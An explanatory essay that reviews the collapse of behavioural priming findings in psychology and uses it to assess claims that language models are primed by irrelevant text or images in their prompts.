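# What the failed replications of behavioural priming teach about priming results in language models

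## What priming means for people and for language models

Priming is the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. The earlier stimulus, called the prime, can be a word, a sentence or a picture. Some priming effects are modest and well established. For example, people recognise the word "doctor" a little faster if they have just read "nurse". From the 1990s, social psychologists reported larger effects, in which a few incidental words changed people's later behaviour, including how fast they walked along a corridor. Independent teams later repeated many of these experiments and could not find the effects. Researchers have since run priming experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some report that irrelevant text or images in a prompt change the answers.

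### Semantic and behavioural priming

Semantic priming means that a person processes a word faster, or more readily, after a related one. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, measured it in 12 high-school students. On each trial, students saw two strings of letters, one above the other, and pressed a "yes" key if both were real words. Some pairs were commonly associated words, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The experimenters made unassociated pairs by swapping partners, so that NURSE went with BUTTER and BREAD with DOCTOR. Correct answers took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs and 940 for unassociated ones, and 11 of the 12 students showed a gap of more than 30 milliseconds. Both words were on the screen together, so strictly speaking neither was a prime. In the version that later became standard, one word precedes the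 other.

The usual explanation for semantic priming is spreading activation, which Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) illustrate with "nurse" and "doctor" in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*. Memory links related concepts more strongly than unrelated ones. When someone reads "nurse", some of the activation spreads to "doctor", so the reader needs less input to recognise that word when it appears. The effect is well established. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) reports it in data from 25,163 participants across 19 languages, though its size varied somewhat between languages.

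Behavioural priming is the claim that an incidental cue changes later judgments or actions. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) gave 34 students at New York University what looked like a language test, in which they had to turn each of 30 sets of five words into a four-word sentence. For one group, half of the sets contained a word related to rudeness, as in "they her bother see usually". A second group saw polite words, such as "respect" in place of "bother", and a third saw neutral words, such as "send". Each student then went to find the experimenter, who was talking to someone else and ignored the student. The rude-word group waited 326 seconds on average before interrupting, the neutral group 519 and the polite group 558. These averages need some care because 21 of the 34 students never interrupted within the ten-minute limit.

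The proposed explanation for how unscrambling "bother" could make someone interrupt is the perception-behaviour link. *The Perception-Behavior Expressway*, by Dijksterhuis and Bargh, argues that the mind uses overlapping representations to perceive an action and to perform it. Anything that activates the representation, including seeing the action or just thinking about it, therefore also creates a tendency to perform it. People act on this tendency unless something inhibits it, such as a conflicting goal, which is why a doctor does not undress when a patient does. The paper's evidence includes recordings from monkeys, in which the same area of the premotor cortex became active when the animal watched someone reach for an object and when it reached for one itself.

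That evidence concerns single movements. Rudeness is a trait that a person can express in many ways. Getting from the word to one of them, in a hallway minutes later, takes several more steps than getting from "nurse" to "doctor", so semantic priming can be real even if behavioural priming fails.

Psychologists more often call the second kind "social priming". The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic traces the history of that name in *What Is "Social Priming"?* (2018) and considers it a misnomer, since there is nothing especially social about seeing money and becoming greedy. "Behavioural priming" is a more accurate name for the claimed effect.

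### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, called the context, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the computation. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates these probabilities with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08.

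A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. To find out whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, a user can put it in the context, add "the sentiment is", and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Everything in the context affects the calculation, including the developer's instructions before the conversation, the user's message, the text the model has generated so far, and any irrelevant sentence. Training can teach a model to give an irrelevant sentence little weight, but it would be odd if the probabilities did not change at all. A change alone is therefore weak evidence for the stronger claims that researchers make about primed models.

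A setting called temperature governs how the software picks a token. The network first produces a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The toy model picks "all" 44% of the time at a temperature of 1, 59% at 0.5, and 95% at 0.1. At 10 it picks "all" 27% of the time, close to an even draw among the four words. Because the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, an experimenter who wants to know how often a model outputs "yes" has to run the prompt many times or read the probabilities directly.

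Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to leave it out of their requests to its model Claude Fable 5.2. That model also has a "thinking" mode, which users cannot switch off, that lets it generate reasoning before it answers. A prime can then affect the answer through the reasoning as well as directly.

In a person, recognising a word and interrupting a conversation are very different responses, and behavioural priming needed the perception-behaviour link to explain how one could lead to the other. A language model's "decision" is a token like any other, so the two kinds of response differ less in a model. This makes an effect of irrelevant text more plausible from the start, but the effect need not go in the direction that the prime's meaning suggests.

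### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether mentioning kindness makes a model more lenient. Each prompt is one sentence about a calendar followed by a question about a refund.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Prime | The calendar on the wall shows a kind man beside a gate. |
| Neutral control | The calendar on the wall shows a tall man beside a gate. |
| Outcome question | A customer wants to return a kettle 35 days after buying it. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. Should the shop give a refund? Answer Yes or No. |

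The calendar sentence is irrelevant to the kettle. If the answer still changes when the calendar sentence does, that is contextual priming, a change in a model's output that comes from earlier, irrelevant material. The neutral control has the same form and length as the prime but lacks its meaning, much as "send" replaced "bother" in Bargh and colleagues' test. If the comparison prompt had no calendar sentence, the researcher could not tell whether an effect came from kindness or from having any extra sentence there.

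Suppose the probability of "Yes" is .50 after the tall man and .56 after the kind one. The shift can be measured as a change in the log-probability margin, which is how *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) measures priming. The margin is the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer minus the logarithm of the probability of the incorrect one. The kettle question has no agreed correct answer, so "Yes" and "No" can take those places. In natural logarithms, the margin is 0 after the control and about 0.24 after the prime, so the priming effect is about 0.24.

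Temperature changes how large this effect looks, although the scores inside the network stay the same. Halving the temperature doubles the margin. If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers, the model would say "Yes" after the kind man 56% of the time at a temperature of 1, 62% at 0.5 and 92% at 0.1. After the tall man, it would say "Yes" 50% of the time at all three temperatures.

Ren and Wang studied repetition priming, the effect of seeing the same word again. They had 15 models classify nouns as living or nonliving, showing each noun four times. In all seven base models, which have only learned to predict text, the margin rose by 5.04 to 6.89 by the fourth appearance. In two of the eight models further trained to follow instructions, it fell. People's response times on a matched task fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds. Because response times and log-probabilities have no common scale,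 Ren and Wang compare only the shape of the effects, such as whether repetition helps or hinders. The same caution applies to any statement that a model is "primed like a human".

### Statistical terms and two kinds of replication

The effect size *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If people who saw a prime average 55 points on a test, the others average 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5.

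A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the prime does nothing. A fair coin lands on the same side at least 61 times in about 3.5% of runs of 100 tosses, so 61 heads has a p-value of .035. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below .05, so about one in twenty tests of a prime that does nothing will be significant by chance.

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For an effect of *d* = 0.5, two groups of 64 people give a power of about 80%. Two groups of 20 give about 34%, so roughly two out of three such studies would miss an effect of that size.

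Preregistration means that researchers put their hypothesis, measures and analysis on record before they see the data. If a prime has no effect, a researcher who tries five independent measures still has a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result, and without preregistration can report that one alone. The 19-language study of semantic priming went further by having a journal accept its plan in July 2022, three years before the results appeared.

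A close replication follows the original materials, measures and procedure as exactly as possible. A close replication of the rudeness experiment would use the same 30 sets of words and the same ten-minute limit. With a language model, it means sending the same prompts to the same version of the model with the same settings.

A conceptual replication tests the same idea with different materials or measures, such as a photograph of a scowling face instead of the 15 rude words, or a parking fine instead of the kettle. According to Mac Giolla and colleagues, close replications test whether a particular finding is credible, while conceptual ones test how far the idea extends. A failed conceptual replication is weak evidence against the original finding, because the change of materials could explain the failure.

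### The method applied to models

*The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tests language models for the kind of priming studied in people. Ong had six models that accept images play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The models were also shown pictures of either kindness and helpfulness or aggressiveness and selfishness. Qwen 2.5 VL defected in an average of 77 rounds out of 200 with the aggressive or selfish pictures and 60 with the kind ones, while LLaMA-3.2 defected in about 159 with either. Ong reports an effect size of 1.97 for Qwen, but the means and standard deviations in the same table give about 1.4 by the definition above, which is still very large.

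Ong cites Bargh and colleagues among the foundational studies that justify looking for priming effects in models. The citation is weak support, because Mac Giolla and colleagues gathered 52 close replications of behavioural priming by independent teams and found an average effect size of 0.002. The model results might still hold up, since they rest on their own data and a model is very different from a human subject. But the experiments use a design familiar from psychology, in which an incidental cue is followed by a choice that seems unrelated to it. Experiments of this kind misled psychologists for more than a decade, and now that researchers are running them on language models, we need to ask which of the faults carry over.

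## How the evidence for behavioural priming in people collapsed

### The walking experiment and its successors

The experiment that made behavioural priming famous comes from the same 1996 paper as the rudeness study. Bargh and colleagues again gave students scrambled sentences to put in order. Half of the students got sentences containing words that Americans associate with old age, such as "bingo", "wrinkle" and "Florida". Once the students thought the study was over, someone secretly timed their walk along the corridor to the lift. Those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly.

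The effect was very large, given that the prime was only a handful of words. In *Elderly Priming*, published on Replication Index in August 2026, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reports effect sizes of d = 1.04 in one study and 0.79 in a second that used essentially the same procedure. Each study had only 30 students, 15 in each group, but the original paper reported both, so the second success looked like a replication of the first.

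Many more primes followed. *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) mentions studies in which the prime "cheetah" made people pick up a questionnaire faster and the prime "politician" made them more long-winded. In one of the most cited studies, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg (1998) asked some people to imagine life as a professor and others to imagine life as a soccer hooligan. Those who imagined being a professor then did 13% better on a trivia test. A 2006 study reported that students who had seen subtle reminders of money worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help. The field also drew on an older experiment by Srull and Wyer (1979), in which people who had unscrambled hostile sentences judged a stranger to be more hostile.

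By 2011 these results had reached the general public. The Nobel-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman described several in his best-seller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and told readers that "disbelief is not an option". The journalist Tom Chivers quotes the line in his 2019 history of the field for Scientific American, *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*.

### Kahneman's letter

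Kahneman became worried within a year. Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, was found to have faked data. Another psychologist had used the field's ordinary statistical methods to produce apparent evidence that students could foresee the future. In early 2012, Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with automatic timing and found no effect.

On 26 September 2012 Kahneman emailed a group of priming researchers that he was still "a general believer" but saw "a train wreck looming" (reproduced in Decision Science News' *Kahneman on the storm of doubts surrounding social priming research*). He proposed a "daisy chain" in which priming laboratories would repeat one another's experiments. Replication is supposed to be cloning, he said in National Geographic's *Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman calls for 'daisy chain' of psychology replications* (2012), "but there are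 mutations and they can be lethal". He wanted priming researchers to do the work because he thought small changes by unskilled experimenters could destroy such subtle effects.

The daisy chain never happened. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the response was mostly silence, with some denial. Cost can't have been the main obstacle, since Schimmack calculates that a total of 400 participants would have given a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40. When the journalist Tom Bartlett asked Bargh in 2013 why he didn't run the walking experiment again, Bargh replied that he would not assign stigmatised research to graduate students who were worried about finding jobs. He added, "I don't think anyone would believe me". Kahneman later admitted that he had trusted the published studies too much when he wrote his book.

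### What the close replications found

Other researchers ran most of the large tests, sometimes with help from the original researchers. Several of the tests were registered replication reports, in which many laboratories follow one preregistered protocol and the published result combines the data from every eligible laboratory, whatever the outcome.

Dijksterhuis volunteered the professor study for such a test. He and two colleagues had already rerun it twice without publishing the results. The overall difference fell from 13% to between 2% and 3% in those reruns, and only men showed it. O'Donnell and colleagues therefore planned to look at men and women separately. Participants spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan. They then answered 30 trivia questions, presented on the computer as a different student's project. Across 23 laboratories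 and 4,493 people, the two groups' scores differed by 0.14%, and the participants' sex made no difference. Dijksterhuis has since told Chivers that the finding "did not pass the test of time".

Srull and Wyer's hostility study did no better when it was repeated. In the original, people who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated a man named Donald about 3 points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who had unscrambled mostly neutral ones. Each of these groups had 8 people, and Wyer has since acknowledged that the published statistics may contain an error. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, repeated the study with 5,610 people in 22 laboratories. Each person unscrambled 30 sentences, of which either 24 or 6 described hostile acts, and then rated the man, now named Ronald to avoid bringing Donald Trump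 to mind.

Participants rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile after the mostly hostile sentences. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.004 to 0.16. Participants also rated some ambiguous acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house. For these acts, the original difference had again been about 3 points, and the new one was 0.08 points in the wrong direction. One notable change in procedure was that students did all the tasks in a single packet in a classroom, while Srull and Wyer had presented the two parts as separate studies. Wyer warned beforehand that this might matter. Even so, the result is a bad sign for the rest of the field. Reading about hostility and then judging someone's hostility involve the same concept, so an effect on judgment should be easier to produce than an effect on walking.

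Two projects may not be representative, so it helps to look at close replications as a whole. Mac Giolla and colleagues found 70 close replications of 49 findings, all originally reported as significant. Only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) gave a significant result in the original direction, and the outcome depended heavily on who ran them.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% confidence interval) |
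|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

Small samples do not explain the failures, since the replications had a median of 126 participants and the originals had 57. The results of the 52 independent replications look much as they would if all the effects were zero. In that case, about one replication would be expected to reach significance in the original direction by chance, and there would be a 27% chance that none did.

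It is less clear why the original authors did so much better. They may simply know how to run their own experiments. Mac Giolla and colleagues find this hard to believe, because it would mean that none of the more than 160 researchers who worked on the independent replications had the necessary skill. Another possibility is that the original teams published their successes more readily than their failures, or analysed their data more freely. Some details support this second explanation. Eleven of the 12 successful replications were not preregistered, and the successes had smaller samples than the failures, with a median of 60 people against 132. Skilled teams should succeed at least as often when they preregister their studies and test more people.

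The review does not prove that every behavioural priming effect is zero. Independent teams had tested only 35 of the 49 findings, and they may have picked the ones that looked doubtful. The literature search also dates mostly from 2020. But none of the 52 close replications by independent teams succeeded, and Mac Giolla and colleagues reasonably conclude that the burden of proof is now on the field's defenders.

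### The meta-analysis that calls priming robust

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined 862 effect sizes from 351 studies in a meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior*, and found an average d of 0.37. They conclude that priming is real and robust, and that the findings should reassure the field. Their evidence covers far more experiments than the close replications do, so it deserves a careful answer.

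The main worry is publication bias: studies with significant results are more likely to be published than studies without them. The walking experiment had 15 people in each group, so a difference between the groups would be significant only if d were about 0.75 or more. If the prime does nothing and 1,000 teams run the experiment, about 25 will find significantly slower walking by chance. If journals publish only those 25 studies, the average published d will be above 0.75, although the true effect is zero.

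Averaging more studies reduces random errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it does not remove publication bias, which pushes the published results in one direction. A larger meta-analysis therefore gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

Dai and colleagues know this, and they applied several corrections. Each one relies on an assumption about which results are missing.

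| Correction | Assumption | Adjusted d |
|---|---|---|
| None | The collected studies are a fair sample | 0.37 |
| PET | Bias grows in proportion to a study's standard error | 0.15 |
| PEESE | Bias grows in proportion to the square of the standard error | 0.29 |
| Selection model, two-tailed | Non-significant results tend to go missing, but significant ones appear whichever way they point | 0.27 |
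| Selection model, one-tailed | Results tend to go missing unless they are significant and positive | 0.03 |
| Sensitivity analysis, extreme case | Significant results are 10,000 times as likely to appear | 0.14 |

PET and PEESE use the fact that a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. If journals favour significant results, small published studies will show larger effects than big ones. PET fits a straight line through the studies:

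d = b₀ + b₁ × SE

Here SE is the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and b₀ is the effect that the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. Dai and colleagues obtained 0.152 for b₀ and 0.99 for b₁, so the line predicts an effect of about 0.51 in a study with 15 people per group and about 0.25 in one with 200. PEESE replaces SE with its square. Researchers usually use PET to test whether any effect is left and, if there is one, use PEESE to estimate its size. The PEESE estimate here is 0.29.

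Some kinds of prime passed the test, but for primes that name a behaviour or a goal, such as "rude" or "achieve", the PET estimate was 0.10 and its confidence interval included zero. Dai and colleagues point out that PET can overcorrect when studies differ as widely as these do.

A selection model instead estimates the average effect across all results, including those that were never published. The estimate is 0.27 if significant results are equally likely to be published in either direction (the two-tailed version), but 0.03 if positive results are favoured (the one-tailed version). Dai and colleagues prefer the two-tailed version because their collection includes negative effects. This is not a very strong reason, since a few negative effects can be published, for instance as secondary measures, even if researchers and journals much prefer positive ones. However, the one-tailed figure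 assumes severe selection, so it only shows how low the effect could be.

The sensitivity analysis is harder for critics to dismiss. Even when Dai and colleagues assumed that significant results were 10,000 times as likely to appear as other results, an effect of 0.14 remained. The average effect was 0.26 in unpublished reports and 0.39 in published ones. But this kind of correction accounts for missing results, not for reported results that are too high, as can happen when a researcher measures several things and reports the one that worked best. Dai and colleagues accept that such selective reporting may have played a role, but they could not check.

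Methods of correcting for publication bias have disagreed about behavioural priming before. In *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015) applied two of them to experiments on religious primes and generosity. PET-PEESE suggested that publication bias explained the whole effect, while a Bayesian correction suggested that a real effect remained. The data could not show which method was right, and the obvious way to find out was to run new, preregistered experiments.

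Dai and colleagues' own collection includes some experiments like that. The 13 effects from preregistered studies average d = 0.02, compared with 0.37 for the other 843 in the analysis. Dai and colleagues set this aside, partly because there are so few of these effects and partly because most of the studies were replications, which they suspect are easier to publish when they fail. The group is weak evidence on its own, since its confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24, but it agrees with other results. An earlier meta-analysis of money priming found an average of 0.01 in preregistered studies, and the two registered reports and the 52 independent replications also came out near zero. It seems unlikely that all of these are wrong in the same way.

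### How uncertain the evidence already was

An average also doesn't show how much the effects vary. In Replication Index's *Priming*, a point-by-point critique of the meta-analysis, Schimmack argues that Dai and colleagues should have given a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. The variances they report imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 between true effects. Taken at face value, a new priming experiment could have a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.2. Someone planning an experiment would learn very little from such a wide range, not even whether to expect the prime to work or to backfire.

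Schimmack's August 2026 analysis covered only old-age primes and the evidence available by 2012, which came to 15 tests from 12 studies in eight articles. After a correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The prediction interval, from −0.10 to 1.03, was so wide that even a replication with a huge sample could have found almost no effect or a very large one without contradicting the earlier studies.

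In the 2012 dispute, Bargh treated the failed replication by Doyen and colleagues as a sign of incompetence, since so many earlier studies had apparently succeeded. Schimmack shows that the failure was in line with the earlier evidence, some of which consisted of weak results that their authors had presented as something else. Bargh's two successes are harder to explain than the failure. If the true effect size was 0.42, a study with 30 people had about a 20% chance of a significant result, and two in a row had about a 4% chance.

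Schimmack, a severe critic of the field, estimates a corrected average effect of 0.42 for old-age primes. That would be a respectable effect if it were accurate, so his estimate does not show that these primes have no effect. He thinks it is probably too high, because researchers have described other failures that were never published. The case against the walking effect depends on the later replications. The older studies mainly show how little anyone knew about the size of the effect when it entered the textbooks.

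### What defenders say

Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, make the most detailed case for the older findings. They accept that the replications failed, and count more than a dozen multi-laboratory projects that tested priming with "essentially zero success". But they suspect that flaws in the projects explain the failures.

Baumeister and colleagues argue that researchers testing their own theory have every reason to run each session carefully, while a laboratory that contributes a small share of the data to a huge project may hurry because it will get its publication anyway. They also noticed that multi-site projects often threw out 20% to 40% of their data, which suggests to them that the participants were bored or not paying attention. In some projects, checks showed that the manipulation had not worked at all. If an experiment meant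 to make people sad leaves them no sadder than the control group, its results can't be used to judge the effects of sadness.

Failed manipulations are worth checking for in any null result, but they are a less convincing explanation for the failed priming replications. McCarthy and colleagues excluded about 13% of their participants, well below the range that worries Baumeister and colleagues, and excluded some of them only because they were outside the required age limits. The theory also held that primes act automatically on people who don't know that the words matter. If the effect needs attentive participants and an experimenter who is trying hard, it is more fragile than researchers originally described. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that incentives made the difference.

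Other defenders now make a narrower claim, that a cue can affect people who already have a related goal. Esther Papies, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, found that words such as "diet" and "thin" on a menu led to healthier choices, but only among people who already had healthy eating as a central goal. *On Priming Action*, by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, analysed 352 effects and found an average of roughly 0.33 to 0.35, with stronger effects for goals that people valued. Gary Latham, an organisational psychologist, disliked Bargh's findings and set out to show that they were wrong. He told Chivers that he has instead found for ten years that words about success help telephone marketers bring in more money. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, by Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports a moderate average effect across workplace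 studies.

This is more plausible than the claim about walking speed. A dieter who sees "diet" on a menu has been reminded of something, and nobody doubts that reminders can work. Evidence for this kind of priming would therefore do little to support the claim that "bingo" slows people down without their knowing it. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* also raises the usual objection to the workplace studies. Dijksterhuis has given up his best-known result, but he told Chivers that he has no doubt that behavioural priming happens in real life, even though the old studies did not test it properly.

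### What did not collapse

Semantic priming is still well supported. Chivers calls it "well established" in the same article that describes the fall of behavioural priming. One meta-analysis, cited by Dai and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.80 for related words shown too briefly for people to notice them. Some researchers doubt that participants in such experiments were always unaware of the words, but semantic priming also occurs with words that everyone can see, as in the 19-language study.

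Repetition priming is similarly well established. In a typical experiment on either effect, each person responds to dozens or hundreds of words, some with a helpful prime and some without, and the researcher compares that person's response times in the two conditions. In the walking study, each participant walked down the corridor only once, so the researchers had to compare different people, some of whom walk slowly whatever they have read.

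Mac Giolla and colleagues excluded experiments that test the same people under different conditions from their review, usually because the published reports lacked the figures needed to calculate d. The 52 failures therefore don't count against that design. Antonia Hamilton, a neuroscientist at University College London, has used it and found that people behaved more helpfully after reading words such as "helping", though the effects were smaller than in the classic studies. Because she tested people in a brain scanner, her groups were small, and other teams would need to repeat the work before it could count as strong evidence.

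## What is claimed when a language model is said to be primed

### Three claims behind one word

A researcher who reports priming in a language model could be making any of three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is context sensitivity, which means that the model's output probabilities differ between two contexts, in either direction. In the kettle example, the model is context-sensitive if "Yes" has a probability of .50 after the tall man and either .51 or .49 after the kind one. A researcher can show this just by running both prompts and comparing the probabilities.

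A directional effect is a shift in the direction that the prime's meaning predicts, beyond what any unrelated text would cause. For example, "kind" should make the refund more likely than an unrelated word in the same place would. The researcher therefore has to name the direction in advance and use a neutral control. One pair of sentences isn't enough, since "kind" and "tall" differ in many ways besides kindness. If kindness causes the shift, "gentle" and "caring" should also make the refund more likely, and "cruel" should not. Ong claims a directional effect for pictures of kindness and aggression.

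The strongest claim is that a humanlike mechanism produces the shift. A shift in the same direction as in people can't establish that, just as a calculator and a child can both get 12 from 7 + 5 by different methods. The evidence would be better if the effect also changed as it does in people when researchers vary conditions such as the delay between prime and response. Experiments that alter the network to show what the effect depends on would also help.

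The comparison also requires a human effect. Semantic and repetition priming do occur in people, but the average effect in independent close replications of behavioural priming is almost exactly zero, so the best evidence suggests that a model whose output shifts strongly after an incidental cue is behaving unlike people.

### Why some change is nearly certain in a model

A language model calculates its output probabilities from everything in the context, so two different contexts can give exactly the same probabilities only if the effects of the difference happen to cancel out.

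*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, "almost surely" give different hidden states to different prompts. The hidden state here is the list of numbers that the network computes at the last token and then converts into probabilities. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist but have a probability of zero.

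The proof starts from the fact that the hidden state is a very smooth function of the network's weights, the numbers that training later adjusts. For any two different prompts, the gap between their hidden states is therefore either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set of settings that has no volume, just as a line has no area. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing one setting with a gap, in which an attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, focuses on the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting weights then have zero probability of falling in the set with no volume.

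*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from hidden states to output probabilities. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two different probabilities can round to the same value. But the paper cites work in which researchers learned to recover a prompt from the output probabilities alone, which would be impossible if different prompts usually gave the same probabilities.

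A prime will therefore almost certainly have some effect, however small, so a significant result may only mean that the researcher ran the prompts often enough. If the calendar sentence raises the probability of "Yes" from .50 to .51, about 39,000 runs of each prompt give 80% power to detect the change. If it raises the probability to .56, about 1,100 runs of each are enough. A researcher who can read the probabilities directly can see that they differ without a test.

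Even a change in the predicted direction is weak evidence if it comes from a single pair of prompts. The model's output is nearly certain to change somewhat, and if it is equally likely to change in either direction, a meaningless prime will appear to work half the time. Ten unrelated pairs would all change in the predicted direction by chance only about once in a thousand times.

With people, by contrast, nobody had a good reason to expect that a few words about old age would make a student walk much more slowly, and there was a general reason to doubt it. *The piranha problem* (2021) argues that an outcome can't have many large and persistent causes, and names social priming among the fields where researchers have run into trouble by expecting them.

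Some arithmetic shows why. If a cue is present half the time and has an effect of size *d*, its share of the variance in the outcome is

*d*² / (*d*² + 4)

In the first walking study, *d* was 1.04, so the cue explained about 21% of the variation in walking speed. Four unrelated cues of that strength would explain 85% of the variation, and five would explain more than 100%, which is impossible. People meet hundreds of words, pictures and sounds in a day, so nearly all of them must have much smaller effects, or effects that depend so heavily on circumstances that nobody could predict them.

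The same arithmetic limits how many cues can have large directional effects on a model's answer across a realistic mix of prompts. It doesn't rule out context sensitivity, because it leaves room for thousands of tiny shifts. A reliable effect of the word "bingo" on people's walking speed would have been a discovery, but we should expect a calendar in the prompt to have some reliable effect on what a model says about a kettle, and only the size and direction of that effect could make it interesting.

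### Priming by words and sentence patterns

The best evidence for directional effects in models comes from experiments on language use. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports 12 preregistered experiments on early versions of ChatGPT and on Vicuna, a smaller open model, with each item run 1,000 times.

One experiment used ambiguous words such as "post", which can mean mail or a job. ChatGPT first received a list of 44 sentences, then 39 ambiguous words, one at a time, and had to reply to each word with an associated word. For a third of the words, an earlier sentence had used the word in its less common meaning, as in "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm". For another third, the sentence contained a synonym instead, such as "job". The rest had no related sentence.

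ChatGPT gave an associate of the less common meaning 53% of the time after a sentence containing the word itself, 38% after the same sentence with a synonym, and 33% after no sentence. Vicuna's figures were 32%, 19% and 15%. The synonym is a good control because the sentence is still about a man who takes a job with accountants, so the topic alone can't explain ChatGPT's 15-point gap between the word and the synonym. The effect is directional, but it is on a word association rather than a decision, and the models are now several generations old.

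The result is weaker evidence of a humanlike mechanism. Cai and colleagues' own explanation is that a transformer represents a word differently depending on the recent text, which makes some associates more likely. This accounts for the result without assuming anything about how people process words. The models also failed to show the human pattern in some other experiments. For instance, people are more likely to take "with the rifle" as a description of the poacher if the story has mentioned two poachers, because the phrase then tells them which one is meant. Neither model made this adjustment.

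Structural priming is the tendency to reuse a sentence pattern. English speakers can say "gave the book to the man" or "gave the man the book". In Cai and colleagues' test, ChatGPT used the "to" pattern 71% of the time when it had used it in the previous sentence, and 58% of the time when it had used the other pattern. But ChatGPT had completed both sentences, so whatever led it to pick a pattern the first time might have led it to pick the same one again.

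Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, avoided this problem by supplying the first sentence themselves. Seven base models then completed openings such as "The student sent the". The first sentence used the pattern being counted, the other pattern, or neither, and some prompts omitted it. The table shows how often the models produced each pattern, averaged across all seven.

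| Earlier sentence | "Gave the book to the man" pattern | "Gave the man the book" pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Neither pattern | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| The other pattern | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| The same pattern | 27.3% | 9.0% |

Compared with a sentence that used neither pattern, the prime seems to raise the "to" pattern by 18.5 points. But a sentence with the *other* pattern also raises it by 11 points, apparently because any sentence about giving something to somebody makes another one more likely. Only the remaining 7.4 points depend on which pattern the models saw. This directional effect appeared in all seven models for both patterns, but using the sentence with neither pattern as the control would have made it look two and a half times as large.

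The effect was stronger when the new sentence was about someone from the earlier one, as in "gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". There, the "gave the man the book" pattern rose from 9% to 21% after a matching prime. This could be due to the repeated noun rather than the connection between the sentences, and Pucci and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate the two. They also found that completions with the primed pattern shared more words with the prime and were closer to it in meaning. Because they sorted the completions by pattern afterwards, this shows that these kinds of repetition are correlated, but not whether one causes another.

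These figures rely on an automatic classifier, which agreed with human labels 86% to 90% of the time. Pucci and colleagues also labelled a sample from three models by hand, with 100 completions in each condition. In all six comparisons, the primed pattern was more common after a priming sentence than without one, but only one increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than the exact percentages.

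Ren and Wang test the mechanism more directly by varying how many other words, from 1 to 15, separate one appearance of a repeated noun from the next. The gap made no difference in any of the seven base models. In most of the instruction-tuned models, repetition helped less as the gap grew, and people's response times showed the same decline. But repetition always helped people and the base models, whereas it made two of the tuned models less sure of the correct answer. So neither group of models matches people in both respects.

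A second experiment had models and people fill in the last word of a sentence. It gave a similar split, except that repetition helped every model. The larger tuned models were no closer to people than the smaller ones. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gain by a noun's fourth appearance was 3.78 in the smallest tuned model and 2.31 in the one with 7 billion parameters, while the one with 14 billion showed a loss of 4.14.

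Ren and Wang also tested what the effect depends on by replacing the models' earlier answers in the context with dots. Only about 15% of the base models' gain remained, so most of it had come from having the right answer already in the prompt. In the tuned models, the same change turned the average gain into a loss.

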